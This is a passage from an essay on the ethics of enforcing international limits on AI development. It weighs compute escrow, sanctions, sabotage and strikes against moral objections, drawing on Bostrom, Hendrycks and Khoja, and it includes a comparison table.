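Institutions can do more about abuse and error than about the question of who is morally liable to be attacked. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states put assets in escrow before they use force, so that a powerful state could not refuse to pay compensation. The Security Council could agree in advance to treat votes on reviewing an attack as procedural, and therefore not subject to veto, so that the attacker could not block the review. Fabre would leave the decision to use force with the Council but have a separate body determine whether force is warranted, and would also have failures to act reviewed.

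An AI treaty could apply the escrow idea to computing power. Before bombing a data centre, a state would have to put an equal amount of its own computing power under the control of an independent body, and would lose it if the body found the strike unjustified. This would remove much of the advantage in attacking a competitor on a pretext. The United States and China would probably resist it, but nobody yet has a better answer to the suspicion that safety rules would serve the states that enforce them.

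### The objection to not enforcing

Refusing to use coercion also leaves people in danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Cities could not have survived for long unless governments stopped nearly everyone from trying. If the urn holds such a technology, the world will need much stronger policing and global governance than it has now. Bostrom does not claim to know that it does, and he warns that those powers could lead to tyranny.

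The moral argument for enforcing an AI limit adds the principle that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on billions of people who have not agreed to it. A state that trains a system it may not be able to control imposes such a risk, so other states may stop it, and arguably have a duty to their own citizens to do so. The argument is powerful for anyone who accepts that the risk is serious. It also explains why a state cannot simply claim that what happens in its own data centres is its own business.

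However, the enforcers may also impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it. In the earlier example, a strike had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that killed 500 million people, many of them in countries on neither side. The consent principle therefore gives enforcers a strong reason to act, but also a strong reason to choose measures that do not risk a war.

A second argument does not depend on accidents. Hendrycks and Khoja view a bid for total dominance as the real aggression, which would make a rival's threat of sabotage self-defense, provided the response is proportionate. This would meet Luban's requirement of a hostile intention. But it covers far fewer cases than the argument from accidents, because it does not apply to a government that wants superintelligence for medicine or economic growth.

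It is also doubtful that gaining overwhelming power amounts to an attack. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and few people now think that this alone would have entitled the Soviet Union to bomb American laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that superintelligence might remove every rival's ability to resist, which a few atomic bombs did not. That would make waiting more dangerous, but the attacker would still have to show that its rival was seeking dominance. A state with its own superintelligence project would find this argument hard to use, because the argument would also justify an attack on that state.

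### Which objections apply to which measures

The objections are stronger against some enforcement measures than others. The table lists chip denial separately from broader sanctions because chip denial can work without making a population suffer.

| Objection | Inspections and chip denial | Broader sanctions | Sabotage and strikes | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target has harmed nobody yet | Weak | Moderate | Strong | The target broke a limit it had accepted, or the training itself endangers others |
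| The harm is disproportionate | Weak | Depends on how broad they are | Strong, especially against a nuclear power | States with no stake in the dispute agree that the measure prevents more harm than it risks, including from war |
| Innocent people suffer for a policy they did not choose | Weak if hospitals and other essential users keep access | Strong | Strong if people die or lose essential services | Narrower measures would fail, essential supplies continue, and the measure ends when the target complies |
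| It is wrong to threaten a wrongful act | Does not apply | Applies if the sanctions would be unjust | Applies if carrying out the threat would do more harm than good | Enforcers threaten only what they could justify doing |
| The rules are unequal | Strong | Strong | Strong | The same ceiling binds the enforcers, and other states get a vote and a share of the benefits |
| Enforcers may be mistaken or dishonest | Moderate, since inspectors could spy and suppliers could favour their own companies | Strong | Strongest, since nobody can undo a death | An independent body checks the evidence, and enforcers pay for unjustified action |

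Covert sabotage is harder to judge than the table suggests. It may kill nobody, as with Stuxnet, so it is often easier to justify than a missile strike. But if the saboteur never admits what it did, the target cannot appeal and no outsider can check the evidence. A panel could examine the case in secret beforehand and publish its findings later, though governments would have to trust it with some of their most sensitive intelligence.

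The conditions for using force will also be hard to meet in time. An independent body might need weeks to examine the evidence, while a large cluster can pass the draft treaty's training limit in little more than a day. States could agree beforehand on what counts as proof, and allow reversible steps on weaker evidence than a strike would need. For example, they could cut the power to a suspect site or suspend its chip licences, and restore them if the suspicion proved false. If no reversible step was available, the enforcers would have to choose between killing people on evidence that might be wrong and allowing a training run that might be as dangerous as they feared.
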